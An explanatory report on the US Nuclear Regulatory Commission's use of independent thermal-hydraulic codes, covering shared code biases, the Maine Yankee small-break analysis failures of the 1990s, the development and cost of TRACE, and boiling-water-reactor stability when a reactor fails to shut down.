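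### When both codes are wrong together

A difference between two codes gives the staff something to investigate, but agreement is harder to interpret. In Xie and colleagues' notation, let the company's code give $y_1$ with a bias of $\delta_1$, and the NRC's code $y_2$ with a bias of $\delta_2$. Reality equals $y_1+\delta_1$ and also $y_2+\delta_2$, so

$$y_1 - y_2 = \delta_2 - \delta_1$$

The comparison shows only the difference between the two codes' biases. If both calculate a cladding temperature that is 100 °F too low, their results will match.

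Different codes probably have similar biases, because large experiments are expensive and developers all over the world test their codes on the same few. In the 1980s, an NRC assessment compared TRAC and RELAP5, two of the older codes that the agency later merged into TRACE, with break-flow tests from Marviken and from a French series called Moby Dick. The TRACE assessment that Bajorek and colleagues describe also includes both series. If two teams adjust their formulas to match results from the same rig, both sets of formulas will reflect any peculiarities in its size, instruments or heaters.

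Different codes can also descend from the same older codes and share their faults. According to its manual, TRACE predicts the change in temperature badly when the pressure differs very greatly between two neighbouring cells, a weakness "inherited from RELAP and TRAC". Any other code that still uses the same form of the energy equation may have the same fault. Input models can be inherited too. In a project that the NRC (2014) published, analysts produced a TRACE model of a test facility by automatically converting an old RELAP5 model. Conversion saves much work, but it would also copy any wrong pipe length from the old file into the new one.

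Tests have found a shortfall shared by two codes. In a study published by the NRC, analysts tested TRACE and MARS-KS, a Korean code that also descends from RELAP5, against two sets of rod-bundle experiments. They used the three-dimensional components of both codes to model the narrow channels between individual rods, which is finer detail than is normal in system codes. Both codes predicted the distribution of steam and water inadequately. An analyst who compared the codes only with each other could have missed how far both were from the measurements.

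The best protection is data that did not shape either code. Wang applied this principle on a small scale when he used 20 of the 74 bundle tests to adjust the model's parameters and kept the other 54 to estimate its bias, because using the same tests for both would hide the error. For a new reactor, the equivalent is an experiment on the new equipment itself. When the NRC assessed TRACE for the AP1000, it relied heavily on confirmatory tests in APEX, an integral test facility that represents that design.

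## Maine Yankee, 1995 to 1997: an approved code used wrongly

Maine Yankee was a pressurised water reactor at Wiscasset, Maine. In the early 1990s its owner, the Maine Yankee Atomic Power Company, used RELAP5YA, a code that the NRC had approved for the plant, to calculate the effects of small pipe breaks. After an anonymous allegation in December 1995, the NRC found that the company had not met the conditions of that approval and had not analysed the full range of possible breaks.

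### Approval without a plant calculation

The NRC originally licensed the plant to produce 2,440 MW of heat, then raised the limit to 2,630 MW in 1978 and 2,700 MW in 1989. The company supported both increases with accident calculations that used a method from Combustion Engineering, the reactor's designer.

Engineers had assumed that emergency cooling able to handle the largest break could handle any smaller one. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which came between the two increases, led the NRC to suspect that a small break might be the worst case. It asked each company to justify its small-break method or get a new one approved. The company then had a year from the approval to apply the method to its own plant and submit the results.

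Yankee Atomic Electric Company, which did engineering work for Maine Yankee, based its new method partly on RELAP, a code the NRC had developed. The NRC approved the result, RELAP5YA, for Maine Yankee in January 1989, with conditions. An NRC task group traced what happened next. Its report is attached to *Response to OIG Event Inquiry 96-04S Regarding Maine Yankee* (Thompson, 1997), a paper for the commissioners by the agency's acting executive director.

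In a phone call on 5 May 1989, a Maine Yankee employee told the NRC's project manager for the plant that the computer model was working and that the company would use it for the next load of fuel. Three days later, the project manager wrote back that this "constitutes implementation" and closed the matter, although the company had not submitted a small-break calculation for the plant.

Maine Yankee did not use RELAP5YA for the next load of fuel either. Yankee Atomic had trouble building a model that followed the pessimistic rules of Appendix K. It produced a partly realistic version of the model in 1990 and an Appendix K version in June 1993. Maine Yankee relied on the 1993 version when it started up with new fuel that October, but it never submitted the analysis for NRC review.

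### The allegation and the power limit

The Maine Yankee plant had been shut down since early 1995 for refuelling and repairs. On 4 December, the NRC received an allegation that Yankee Atomic had knowingly performed inadequate analyses to support the power increases, and that Maine Yankee had known this and misled the agency. A week later, five NRC staff and two state representatives spent four days examining records at Yankee Atomic's headquarters in Bolton, Massachusetts. After a public meeting on 18 December, Maine Yankee offered to limit the plant's power.

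The NRC made the limit binding in an order of 3 January 1996. The plant could run at no more than 2,440 MW, its original licensed power and about 90% of its maximum at the time, 2,700 MW. The order also limited the air pressure inside the containment, because the allegation covered the containment analysis too. The company had to submit a new small-break analysis that met the regulations before the plant could return to that maximum.

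To restart at the lower power, the company had to show that the plant was safe without relying on RELAP5YA. An inspection report enclosed in a letter from the NRC (1997) to a member of the public describes two calculations. In one, the company started from an old Combustion Engineering analysis and added or subtracted the effect of each later change to the plant and the method, which gave a peak cladding temperature below 1,760 °F for a small break. In the other, it ran the 1977 version of the Combustion Engineering method directly on the current plant and got less than 1,620 °F. Both figures were far below the 2,200 °F limit. They were also below the 2,171 °F the company had calculated for a large break at 2,700 MW, so the large break still determined how the plant could operate.

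The reactor restarted on 11 January. NRC inspectors went back to Bolton later that month to check the files behind the calculations, and accepted them.

The NRC seems not to have run its own calculation, though it had suitable codes, including TRACE's predecessors RELAP5 and TRAC. The letter's recipient, Henry Myers of Peaks Island, Maine, had asked what analysis the staff had done to decide at which power levels a large break would remain the worst case. NRC chairman Shirley Ann Jackson replied that the staff had "judged" the reduction necessary to allow for uncertainties in the small-break models, and cited the company's calculations and the staff's audit of them. The task group's history of the case doesn't mention any staff calculation before or after the allegation either. The staff may have done one without reporting it, but Jackson would have had every reason to mention it in her reply.

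### The missing breaks

Maine Yankee had one code for small breaks and another for large ones, and neither covered the break sizes in between. The company therefore could not show, as 10 CFR 50.46 requires, that it had found the worst break.

| Break area | Diameter of a round hole with this area | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 ft² | 13 cm | RELAP5YA calculated its highest cladding temperature |
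| 0.35 ft² | 20 cm | RELAP5YA stopped because of numerical errors |
| 0.5 ft² | 24 cm | The older Combustion Engineering method had found the worst small break at about this size |
| 0.6 ft² | 27 cm | The large-break code could run down to this size, as the company showed in 1996 |
| 0.7 ft² | 29 cm | The NRC's approval of RELAP5YA extended to this size |

For a 0.35 ft² break, RELAP5YA failed to converge after the emergency water tanks began to discharge. Yankee Atomic decided that this didn't matter. The calculated peak temperature had fallen steadily as the break grew beyond 0.15 ft², so its engineers concluded that they had already passed the worst case.

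There were two good reasons to doubt this. The results oscillated more and more as the break size approached 0.35 ft², which made the downward trend less trustworthy. The company's previous method, which it had used for about 20 years, had also put the worst small break at about 0.5 ft², a size the new code could not calculate. The large-break code was not a valid substitute, because nobody had compared its predictions with experiments on breaks of that size.

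### The misapplied correlation

The other main fault concerned the downcomer, the ring-shaped space between the reactor vessel's wall and the core. Emergency water enters at the top and has to flow down to the bottom of the vessel before it can rise through the core. In an accident, some of it can be swept out through the broken pipe instead. The Alb-Chambre correlation estimates how much gets through. It gives a penetration factor:

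$$\text{penetration factor} = \frac{\text{flow of emergency water reaching the bottom of the vessel}}{\text{flow of emergency water injected}}$$

The factor must lie between 0, when all the water is lost, and 1, when all of it gets through. In a formal demand for an explanation in December 1997, the NRC described what Yankee Atomic did with the correlation. The demand is filed with a letter from Senator Olympia Snowe of Maine (1998).

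Yankee Atomic used penetration factors between 0.96 and 1.0, so in its calculation nearly all the water reached the bottom. According to the NRC, the correct calculation would have given values between about −0.67 and −0.78. These negative values are physically impossible, which suggested the engineers had also made other mistakes in applying the correlation.

The engineers then used their penetration factors to set the flow resistance in the downcomer. Their model divided the downcomer into two halves, one on the side of the broken pipe, joined by a single connection. They gave this connection a loss coefficient of 600, up from 0.6 in the original model. For a given pressure difference, multiplying the coefficient by 1,000 reduces the flow speed by a factor of about 32. Very little of the water injected into the intact half could therefore cross to the broken side and escape, so more was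 left to cool the core.

In its 1997 demand, the NRC concluded that the model overpredicted core cooling. In its final decision a year later, it still called the penetration factors and the flow resistance unjustified but did not repeat the claim about cooling.

### Why the NRC had not noticed

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency itself, issued a report in May 1996. According to the summary in Thompson's attachment, the staff normally reviewed a code together with its application to a particular plant, but they had reviewed RELAP5YA on its own. They did not follow up on the conditions of the approval and learned only in December 1995 that the company had failed to meet five of them.

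The project manager who closed the matter in 1989 had not asked the technical staff to review his letter, as was the usual practice. None of the staff who were sent copies questioned it. The NRC had no formal system for tracking what companies promised to do. One former project manager told the investigators that he avoided taking notes of conversations with licensees and destroyed any he took. The inspector general found a "theme" of reliance on the licensee throughout the case.

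The power increase gave the NRC another chance to catch the problem in July 1989, two months after the project manager's letter. The reviewer looked at some analyses that used unapproved methods, but did not mention that the company had used the old small-break method instead of the newly approved RELAP5YA.

The task group looked at how the NRC had reviewed companies' methods for analyzing loss-of-coolant accidents. For nearly every method, the company had supplied a sample application, in which it used the method to analyze a plant. The two exceptions were RELAP5YA and a large-break method from the fuel supplier Siemens, and the NRC later discovered problems with both. Two cases don't prove much, but a sample application would at least have required Yankee Atomic to analyze a plant with its code before the NRC approved it.

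The evidence was also available in writing. Yankee Atomic's 1993 report on the analysis stated that the run for the 0.35 ft² break had "terminated". In 1997, the NRC argued that only an expert in such codes would have understood this to mean that the code had failed. But the NRC employed such experts, and one of them could have found the gap by reading the report.

### The Independent Safety Assessment

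The governor of Maine was worried about both the plant and the NRC's oversight of it. Jackson ordered an Independent Safety Assessment, which an NRC team carried out in July and August 1996. The team compared the plant with its design and licence and covered much more than accident codes.

Some of its findings were about equipment. The company, prompted by the team, discovered a cut wire that would have prevented a high-pressure injection pump from starting automatically in an accident. The fault had apparently existed since 1991. A confirmatory analysis would not have revealed it, because the staff would have modelled the pump as the company described it.

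The team also audited Yankee Atomic's computer codes, and the NRC had outside specialists review that audit. One of these reviews, Wolf's *Peer Review of Maine Yankee Independent Safety Assessment Team Findings* (1996), praised the team's mix of skills, its detailed questions and its demands for further calculations, and said the NRC had never before covered so many issues in such a short time. Wolf's review dealt mainly with codes for other kinds of accident, such as a broken steam line, so it does not independently confirm the faults in the small-break analysis.

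However, Wolf found similar habits elsewhere at Yankee Atomic. The company handled its codes for core physics and fuel very well, but it used RETRAN, a system code, too much as a "black box". It had dismissed the NRC's conditions on RETRAN as unimportant without running calculations to test this, and it had not compared its use of the code with well-known experiments. Overall, Wolf rated Yankee Atomic's work as very good to excellent in areas "driven by economics" but only satisfactory on system safety.

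At the audit team's insistence, Yankee Atomic compared its RETRAN model with a steam-line experiment in a scaled test facility. The results suggested that the model was pessimistic overall, although Wolf wanted more tests. He credited the team with finding a new safety question about the containment spray pumps. Yankee Atomic's analysis of the pumps depended on knowing the water temperature to within about 1 °F but treated the entire containment as one uniform volume.

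Wolf also criticised the NRC for sometimes attaching different conditions to the same code in its general approval and in its approvals for particular plants, and for having no single place where staff could find everything the agency knew about a code.

### What the NRC changed

The task group found that the problems went beyond Maine Yankee. It examined 22 past power increases that had needed a new safety review, and the reviews varied widely in scope. When a company had used a new code, the reviewers generally had not confirmed that the company met the conditions of the code's approval. NRC inspectors had looked at 26 analyses for new fuel loads since 1994, but had not focused on loss-of-coolant methods or recorded any check of the approval conditions.

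The group recommended several changes:

- Companies should have to submit sample applications when they ask for approval of a code.
- Staff should check the approval conditions whenever they review a use of the code, and inspectors should pay more attention to loss-of-coolant analyses.
- The NRC should keep a catalogue of codes, with their approvals and limits.
- Reviewers should have a standard procedure for power increases, and the NRC should later use it to re-examine increases that it had already approved.

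If a company switched codes for a power increase, the group also wanted it to run the new code at the old power level first. Otherwise, a new code that predicts lower temperatures could hide the effect of the extra power.

By February 1997, the NRC had revised its internal instructions on who could sign letters and how to handle unsolicited information. It had also drafted a contract for the catalogue of codes and planned more inspections for that year. Managers were still considering most of the other recommendations. In December 2000, members of the ACRS asked for copies of the NRC's *Report of the Maine Yankee Lessons Learned Task Group* (1996) while discussing power increases.

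Because of doubts about whether the NRC could enforce the conditions in its approvals, managers told the staff to stop imposing them. Companies would instead commit themselves to any restrictions. But the NRC's lawyers had recently emphasised that such commitments weren't legally binding either, unless the agency put them in an order or a licence.

### The company's defence and the outcome

NRC investigators concluded in September 1996 that Maine Yankee and Yankee Atomic had broken the rules wilfully. Maine Yankee replied that its engineers had honestly believed they had found the worst small break, and that a large break was worse in any case. It also argued that it had not hidden the code's failure, because the 1993 report mentioned the failure.

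Duke Engineering & Services, which had bought the part of Yankee Atomic responsible for the analysis, made the technical case harder to defend at an enforcement meeting in April 1998. It acknowledged that engineers using a new code for the first time normally analyze breaks at regular intervals across the whole range of sizes. It also could not say what temperatures RELAP5YA would have calculated in the missing range.

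In the NRC's *Notice of Violation* (October 1998), the staff rejected the finding of wilfulness and put the violations down to poor judgement. They accepted that the company had acted in good faith and had not concealed the failure. They also acknowledged that later analysis had shown a large break to be the worst case, so the gap had no actual safety consequence. But the company had run the plant from October 1993 to January 1995 without having demonstrated that a large break was the worst case.

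The NRC classed the incomplete range of breaks as a Severity Level II problem, meaning it was of "very significant regulatory concern". It classed the misuse of the Alb-Chambre correlation as a less serious Level IV violation. The agency considered a large fine for the plant's wider failings but did not impose one, because the company had replaced nearly all of its management, ran no other nuclear plants, and had permanently closed Maine Yankee in August 1997. The plant had been shut down since December 1996.

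### Would a rerun have found the fault?

If the NRC staff had checked the 1993 analysis with their own code, the natural case to rerun would have been the 0.15 ft² break, which the company presented as the worst. Rerunning only that case would not have revealed the breaks missing from the company's analysis. If the staff had run the full range, they would have found that the company had no result at 0.5 ft², but a list of the breaks it had analysed would have shown them the same thing.

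A rerun was more likely to expose the fault in the downcomer, provided the staff built their own input model. They would probably have chosen a much lower resistance, and the code would then have calculated more water lost through the break and hotter cladding. That would have given them a reason to compare the flows in the two models. Rerunning the company's input file would have reproduced the error. An audit was the more direct method here too, because a reviewer who opened the file could have seen the 600 and asked where it came from.

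Rerunning the analysis with an NRC code could also have reassured the staff too easily. The company's later calculations with the older method gave temperatures far below the limit. If the NRC code had given similar results, the staff might have accepted the analysis even though it did not meet the regulation or the conditions of the code's approval.

Five people carried out the December 1995 audit in four days, although they knew where to look because of an allegation. They established that the analysis was defective, but not how hot the fuel might get. For that, the NRC depended on new calculations by the company, and the supporting files were kept at the same contractor the NRC was investigating. The NRC's own calculation would have been most useful here. But the company submitted its restart analysis within a week of the order, so the NRC staff would have needed a working model of the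 plant before the allegation arrived.

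## Building TRACE, and what an independent code costs

At the time of the Maine Yankee allegation, the NRC had two system codes for pressurised water reactors and two more for boiling water reactors, each with its own developers. *Thermal-Hydraulic Five-Year Research Plan* (September 1996), by the agency's executive director, James Taylor, proposed merging the four codes within about five years. The merged code eventually became TRACE. Version 5.0, the first to go through the NRC's full validation, came out in 2007.

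### Four codes with overlapping jobs

| Code | Reactor type | Main use | Where the developers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELAP5 | Pressurised water | Small breaks and slower events, mostly with one-dimensional flow | Idaho National Engineering Laboratory |
| TRAC-P | Pressurised water | Large breaks, with three-dimensional flow | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| TRAC-B | Boiling water | Detailed flow, including special equipment such as jet pumps | Penn State University |
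| RAMONA | Boiling water | Power throughout the core in three dimensions, with a very simple flow model | Brookhaven National Laboratory |

The NRC's website lists only RELAP5 and the two TRAC codes as TRACE's predecessors, but Taylor also includes RAMONA, as do Bajorek and colleagues.

RELAP5 was meant to be the quick, simple code and TRAC-P the detailed one. Over the years their abilities converged, although they often used different formulas for the same process. The NRC then paid for much of the work twice. When Westinghouse proposed the AP600, a smaller forerunner of the AP1000, Idaho built an input model of it for RELAP5 and Los Alamos built another for TRAC-P. Developers also had to revise the input models whenever a code's input format changed and test each code separately against experiments.

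The codes also dated from the 1970s, when computers had very little memory. Programmers had packed the data so tightly that later engineers struggled to read the code. Taylor estimated that finding and correcting an error took two to four times as long as in well-engineered software. The physical formulas had become entangled with the methods for solving the equations, so improving one formula could make unrelated results worse.

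The agency had let its own expertise decline too. In 1988 it revised 50.46 to allow realistic calculations, and funding for this research then fell. An ACRS letter quotes a member of the licensing staff who said in May 1989 that his office was "not relying extensively on the codes" for current issues. A representative of the research office added that further development was unlikely to change much. Then companies proposed reactors that cool themselves by gravity and natural circulation, which involve lower pressures and weaker flows than the codes were built for. The NRC had to rebuild its expertise quickly, and Taylor reported that doing this as a "crash program" took a great deal of time and money.

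### From the plan to version 5.0

Taylor wanted to combine TRAC-P, TRAC-B and RAMONA by the end of fiscal year 1998 and add RELAP5's abilities over the following three years. He expected the developers to write a new program and move the old formulas into it, because he thought this would be cheaper than modernising an old code.

On the advice of a group of outside experts, the staff did the opposite. They took TRAC-P as the base, translated it into a newer version of the Fortran programming language, and rebuilt TRAC-B's components out of TRAC-P's. They called the result TRAC-M.

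In 2000, Boehnert sent the ACRS a progress report by William Travers, a later executive director (*EDO Memorandum to the Commission*). The NRC had hired four engineers so that it could merge the codes itself, but three left during 1998 and 1999, when other employers were competing for their skills. The budget also fell 20% short over four years. The first stage finished about a year late. In May 2000 the research office gave the licensing staff a test version that could do the work of TRAC-P, TRAC-B and RAMONA. Travers wrote that the staff were confident of finishing the rest in fiscal year 2002.

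They were off by about five years. According to Bajorek and colleagues, the wave of new reactor designs that began around 2001 made the work harder, because each design contained equipment or conditions that needed new formulas and tests. The developers were therefore extending the code before they had finished merging it.

Work on TRACE continued after 2007. By 2015 the NRC had issued another four fully validated versions and many smaller updates. It was replacing the fuel models that TRACE inherited from the older codes, because it had found shortcomings in them. It was also still working on a larger change, to model droplets and liquid films separately.

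RELAP5 also lasted much longer than Taylor intended. The staff used it to check the AP1000 because they had already used it for the AP600. In 2015 the NRC still described phasing it out as an objective, so the agency maintained both the new code and the most important old one for most of two decades.

### The ACRS loses patience

The ACRS supported the merger from the start and commended the staff for a plan it thought could "revitalize" the research. It was less happy by 15 February 2005, when its thermal-hydraulics subcommittee met to review progress. The meeting's transcript is in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal-Hydraulic Phenomenon Committee* (2005).

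Victor Ransom, who chaired the meeting, said the committee was concerned about how long TRACE was taking to make a significant contribution to safety and licensing. He said the committee had seen "several instances" in the previous three years in which a single, tested NRC code could have made a safety issue easier to resolve. He didn't name them in this statement.

His colleague Graham Wallis raised a likely example later in the meeting. Owners of boiling water reactors were asking to run them at much higher power, which can make the power and water flow oscillate. Wallis asked whether the code developers could help the licensing staff judge this. Joseph Staudenmeier of the research office said no. The method was still under development, and he wanted to test it against more measurements from the Ringhals power plant in Sweden and the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

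Wallis said the licensing staff usually relied on "a presentation from industry" and involved the code developers only if they began to doubt it. He would have expected the agency always to check something as important as the effect of a 25% power increase on stability. Staudenmeier replied, "you would think that", but said the licensing staff believed they already knew enough to approve the increases. The exchange shows that the NRC was approving large power increases without a tested tool of its own for one of the main risks. It doesn't show that any approval was wrong, because Staudenmeier had not reviewed those cases himself.

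Wallis also mentioned Waterford 3, a pressurised water reactor in Louisiana. He understood that the calculated temperature in a pipe break had limited its power increase to 8% instead of 10%. Staudenmeier recalled a small-break experiment in which the peak temperature was about 650 degrees and TRACE predicted about 700. Temperatures in licensing calculations are typically much higher, so the error might be different in a real case. But at a plant like Waterford 3, a 50-degree error could determine how much power the owner may produce.

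In the project's eighth year, Ransom said that some of the slides could have been written 20 years earlier.

Staudenmeier blamed TRACE's delay partly on a change in the aim of the tool for converting old RELAP5 input models. The tool was originally meant to help analysts convert the models and identify the parts they had to do by hand. Later it was meant to convert everything without help and give answers at least as good as RELAP5's. In 2005 it still worked only for fairly simple models. Staudenmeier thought this had delayed TRACE by at least a year and probably closer to two, and that the developers should have improved the physical formulas first.

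The other reason was that managers kept moving people to different work. Staudenmeier had joined the research office to work on TRACE, but spent about three-quarters of his first two years on other things. The colleague who checked and installed every change to the code had recently lost much of his time to computer security, after the agency took the team's computers off its main network. He usually had 10 to 15 changes waiting.

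The staff also had to answer an anonymous letter to the ACRS that criticised the code's numerical methods and testing. Ransom suggested having outside experts review TRACE straight away. Staudenmeier wanted to wait about two years, until the documentation was complete, but Ransom warned that any faults would be harder to fix by then. Money was also a problem: "Everybody likes peer review. Nobody likes to budget for peer review." The NRC later discussed a peer review of TRACE with the ACRS.

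Staudenmeier wasn't worried about a hidden fault in the numerical methods, because the other codes all gave similar answers to TRACE and would have to be wrong too. But he also told the NRC meeting that most reactor vendors' models were based on NRC codes, which makes the agreement between codes much less reassuring.

However, the licensing staff had already used the unfinished TRACE code to calculate pipe breaks in the ESBWR, a new boiling water reactor from General Electric (GE). Comparing the results with GE's led to further questions for the company and revealed errors in its calculations. In a way this strengthens Ransom's complaint, since TRACE helped reveal these errors before its developers had properly tested it and might have helped reveal others if it had been ready sooner.

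### What the work costs

The NRC does not appear to publish a cost figure for confirmatory analysis alone. At the 2005 meeting, Wallis asked whether anyone tracked the hours TRACE was used for regulatory purposes, and Staudenmeier didn't know of anyone who did. The available figures come from different years and cover different things, so they can't be added up to give a total cost.

**Code development.** Taylor budgeted $6.6 million a year for thermal-hydraulic research in fiscal years 1997 and 1998, and assumed the same amount each year through 2001, for a five-year total of $33 million before the shortfall. This was meant to pay for experiments and in-house expertise as well as the codes. In 2005, Staudenmeier estimated that TRACE had the equivalent of about five full-time developers, but nearly all the people working on it were part-time. The only person who worked on its general upkeep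 more or less full-time was at a contractor, Information Systems Laboratories (ISL).

The research office planned experiments at several universities to fill gaps in the data. Boehnert gives timetables for them but no separate costs. At the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers studied boiling at low pressure, where the existing model predicted far too little steam. At Oregon State University, researchers measured how steam and water separate at a T-junction, but lost time when graduate students left.

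Researchers at Penn State studied how water cools a hot rod bundle as it refills the core. Their programme began in November 1998, and the NRC expected to have the resulting formula in its code at the end of 2002. In 2005 the NRC had just added an interim version, and Staudenmeier expected work on the full version to start in 2006 at the earliest. Wallis worried that the experiments would end before anyone tried to use the results. Modellers who then found a gap in the data would have nobody to ask for another test.

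The NRC also supported larger facilities that represented whole cooling systems. It planned to trade their results for data from similar facilities in Japan and France, so it would not have to build everything itself. The ACRS wanted the NRC to explain more specifically why new experiments were needed and what it would gain from them.

Taylor wrote that preparing an input model took "monumental efforts", but did not say how much one cost. Reusing old models reduces the work, though a new design may have no earlier model to adapt. In 2005 the staff had models in TRACE's format for almost every kind of American plant, and Staudenmeier was adapting an old TRAC-P model for a study of pipe breaks.

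Part of the ESBWR's emergency cooling depends on tubes in which steam condenses while mixed with gases that do not condense, such as nitrogen. Joe Kelly, of the research office, told the NRC meeting that TRACE's existing model of this process was "pretty lousy". He collected measurements from several laboratories and compared formulas against them. One early formula, used outside the conditions it was made for, overestimated average heat transfer by 260%. Kelly wrote a new model, but it went unused for a time because no contractor was available to add it to TRACE.

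He had also prepared condensation models for the rest of the ESBWR's containment, but the staff put these aside because they would take too long to install. The licensing office wanted to finish the whole review within 18 months of receiving the application, so the staff connected TRACE to an existing containment code.

The work can also be wasted. The ACR-700 was a Canadian design with horizontal fuel channels, for which TRACE lacked suitable flow models. Staudenmeier expected ISL's work on this reactor alone to take about three person-years if it continued for more than another year. The developers had results from only one test of a complete cooling system. The companies behind the design were already losing interest, but the developers kept working because nobody had told them to stop.

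A note in Taylor's budget sets aside $1.6 million in 1997 and $1.1 million in 1998 for work related to the AP600, on top of the general research money. These amounts are the closest thing to a price for one design, but they may cover more than calculations, and they leave out what the NRC spent in other years.

Computer time is a minor cost. In 2005, one calculation of a large pipe break took four or five hours on Staudenmeier's three-year-old machine. A realistic analysis needs many such runs, with uncertain inputs varied at random. If an analyst makes $n$ runs, the chance that at least one result lies above the 95th percentile of all possible results is

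$$1 - 0.95^n$$

This first exceeds 95% at $n = 59$, so companies often make 59 runs and compare the highest temperature with the limit. At five hours each, the runs would have taken about 12 days on that one machine, or about 10 hours on 15 machines twice as fast. Deciding how far each formula could be wrong takes more work, because it means going back to the experiments. In 2005 TRACE had only a limited ability to vary its formulas within such margins of error. By 2015 users could assign a range to individual formulas, according to Bajorek and colleagues, but the NRC was still working out which ranges to recommend.

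**Training.** A new user can learn to run TRACE in a few days or a week, and university students have used it in class. But Staudenmeier said that understanding the results takes "years of training and experience", mainly because the flow of steam and water is difficult to understand. A regulator that loses an experienced analyst therefore can't replace them during a single review, however much it is willing to pay.

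### Who pays

Congress requires the NRC to recover most of its budget through fees. An applicant pays by the hour for the NRC's work on its application, at roughly $300 an hour in the mid-2020s. A 2024 law cuts this rate by more than half for advanced reactor applicants. Companies that already run reactors also pay an annual fee, which covers general work that the NRC can't bill to one applicant. An applicant would therefore normally pay for a confirmatory analysis of its application, while companies with existing reactors pay for much of the codes' upkeep. Public money covers certain exceptions, including general preparations for regulating advanced reactors.

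Companies that use the codes contribute very little to their cost. NRC's web page *Obtaining the Codes*, last reviewed in September 2026, lists the prices. An American company can pay $5,000 a year for TRACE with technical support and updates, or $1,000 once with help only for installation. American universities get TRACE free but without support. A private American company pays $2,500 once for MELCOR. Even a hundred companies paying the highest price for TRACE would bring in only $500,000 a year.

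Foreign regulators and their research organisations get TRACE through the Code Applications and Maintenance Program (CAMP), to which member countries contribute money or work. They get MELCOR in the same way, through the NRC's Cooperative Severe Accident Research Program (CSARP). CAMP had 23 member countries in 1997 (Callan, *Commercial Use of NRC-Developed Thermal-Hydraulic Codes by Non-U.S. Organizations*, 1997) and about 30 by 2015. Callan's paper concerned restrictions on members' commercial use of the codes.

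The members' work is probably worth more to the NRC than the prices it charges in the United States. By 2015 members had produced more than 30 reports on the NRC's codes. Bajorek and colleagues list tests from seven additional experiments on whole cooling systems, and studies of Russian and Canadian reactor types that the NRC had less reason to examine itself. Some earlier reports that the NRC lists compare a TRAC code's results with events at working reactors in Sweden. Members also submit corrections and improvements to the codes.

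A larger group of users also finds more errors. John Mahaffy, who developed TRACE's numerical methods at Penn State, told the NRC meeting that a US Navy laboratory ran the code for far more hours than the NRC's usual users did and reported problems back.

But sharing TRACE may make it less useful as an independent check. Staudenmeier said that nothing would stop a company from adding its own changes to TRACE and asking the NRC to approve the result. Yankee Atomic had done much the same with RELAP.

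### The industry's case

NuScale, which designs small modular reactors, says that preparing its first design application and taking it through the NRC's review cost over half a billion dollars. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, has proposed a target of under two years and $10 million for a review. A company can reasonably object to independent calculations because it has already paid for its own analysis, may then have to pay the NRC to repeat part of it, and has little control over how many hours the staff spend.

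Very little of NuScale's half a billion dollars can have paid directly for NRC calculations. At $300 an hour, that sum would buy about 1.7 million hours, or more than a thousand years of work by one person. Most of the money must have been spent on the company's own engineering, testing and documents, much of which NuScale would need for any careful review.

As a rough guide, the ACR-700's three person-years would cost about $1.35 million, at 1,500 hours per person-year and $300 an hour. That is less than 0.3% of NuScale's figure, but more than 13% of the Nuclear Energy Institute's $10 million target. If the industry got that target, the NRC would find it much harder to justify a large independent calculation for each design.

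Besides the hours spent on the calculation, resolving a discrepancy takes the company's time, and the delay can cost more than the NRC's bill. Nobody seems to have separated these costs from the other costs of a review. GE had to spend time on the errors that TRACE helped to find in the ESBWR calculations, but it needed to correct them anyway, so not all of this cost is waste.

The NRC's main argument for having its own codes predates the industry's target. Taylor argued in 1996 that the agency needed its own codes and experts because suitable tools did not exist outside the nuclear industry, and companies within it had a conflict of interest. He also wrote that the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 mandated independent analysis. The Act did give the NRC a research office, but it is a weaker argument for running any particular calculation, since NRC staff decide when to run one. The 2016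 job aid's limits on such calculations also help contain the cost.

Taylor's warning about crash programmes is more relevant to the two-year target. Kelly's condensation model and the Penn State experiments both took too long to fit comfortably inside a two-year review. To check a new design in that time, the NRC needs the analysts, the formulas and most of the data before the application arrives. Existing plants would pay for much of that preparation through their annual fees, and some of it would be for reactors that nobody builds.

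## Boiling water reactors that fail to shut down: TRACE against the vendor's code

In 2005, TRACE was not ready to help the NRC's licensing staff judge power oscillations in boiling water reactors. By 2011, the staff had compared it with the measurements from Ringhals and Peach Bottom that Staudenmeier had wanted to use. Owners who had raised the power of their boiling water reactors now wanted to run them with less water flowing through the core. The NRC used TRACE, coupled to PARCS, to study what would happen if such a reactor failed to shut down. In the worst case that Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated for the agency, some cladding reached nearly 2,600 °F, above the 2,200 °F limit.

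### How a reactor starts to oscillate

In a boiling water reactor, water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine directly. If the turbine suddenly stops (a "turbine trip"), control rods should shoot into the core within seconds and end the chain reaction. Engineers call this a scram. An "anticipated transient without scram" (ATWS) is a fairly ordinary disturbance, such as a turbine trip, in which the rods do not go in.

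The plant has a second way to reduce power. Water slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to cause fission, and steam slows them much less. After a turbine trip, the pumps that drive water through the core stop automatically. With less flow, more of the water in the core turns to steam, and the power drops. Some water keeps moving by natural circulation, because the boiling mixture in the core is lighter than the water around it.

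But the turbine also supplied the steam that preheats the water returning to the reactor. Without that steam, colder water reaches the core, less of it boils, and the power climbs again. The power also shifts towards the bottom of the core, which, together with high power and low flow, makes the reactor prone to oscillate.

Suppose a little more water than usual enters a fuel channel. The power rises and, after a short delay while heat passes out through the fuel, more steam forms. The steam increases friction and holds back the incoming water. The power then falls, the steam clears, and the water rushes back. The decay ratio measures what happens next:

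$$\text{decay ratio} = \frac{\text{size of one swing}}{\text{size of the swing before it}}$$

Power oscillations grow if the decay ratio, the size of each swing relative to the one before, is above 1, and die out if it is below 1. On 25 February 1999, oscillations at the Oskarshamn-2 plant in Sweden reached a decay ratio of more than 1.3. At a ratio of 1.3, a swing grows almost fourteenfold in ten cycles. Kozlowski, Netterbrant and colleagues reproduced both the start of the oscillations and their growth in *TRACE/PARCS Validation for BWR Stability Based on OECD/NEA Oskarshamn-2 Benchmark*.

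### Why MELLLA+ makes it harder

Yarsky (2011) describes the expanded operating range, called Maximum Extended Load Line Limit Analysis Plus (MELLLA+), for the NRC in *Applicability of TRACE/PARCS to MELLLA+ BWR ATWS Analyses*. MELLLA+ lets a reactor run at up to 120% of its original licensed power with as little as 80% of its rated core flow. Operators can adjust the reactor by changing the flow instead of rearranging control rods. The extra steam in the upper core also helps produce plutonium, which the reactor can use as fuel.

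At that corner of the range, each kilogram of water carries away 50% more heat than at the original power and full flow. After the pumps stop, the share of steam in the core tends to settle at about its previous level. A reactor that started with a high ratio of power to flow therefore still has a high ratio, and stopping the pumps reduces its power less. It may start to oscillate before the incoming water has cooled much.

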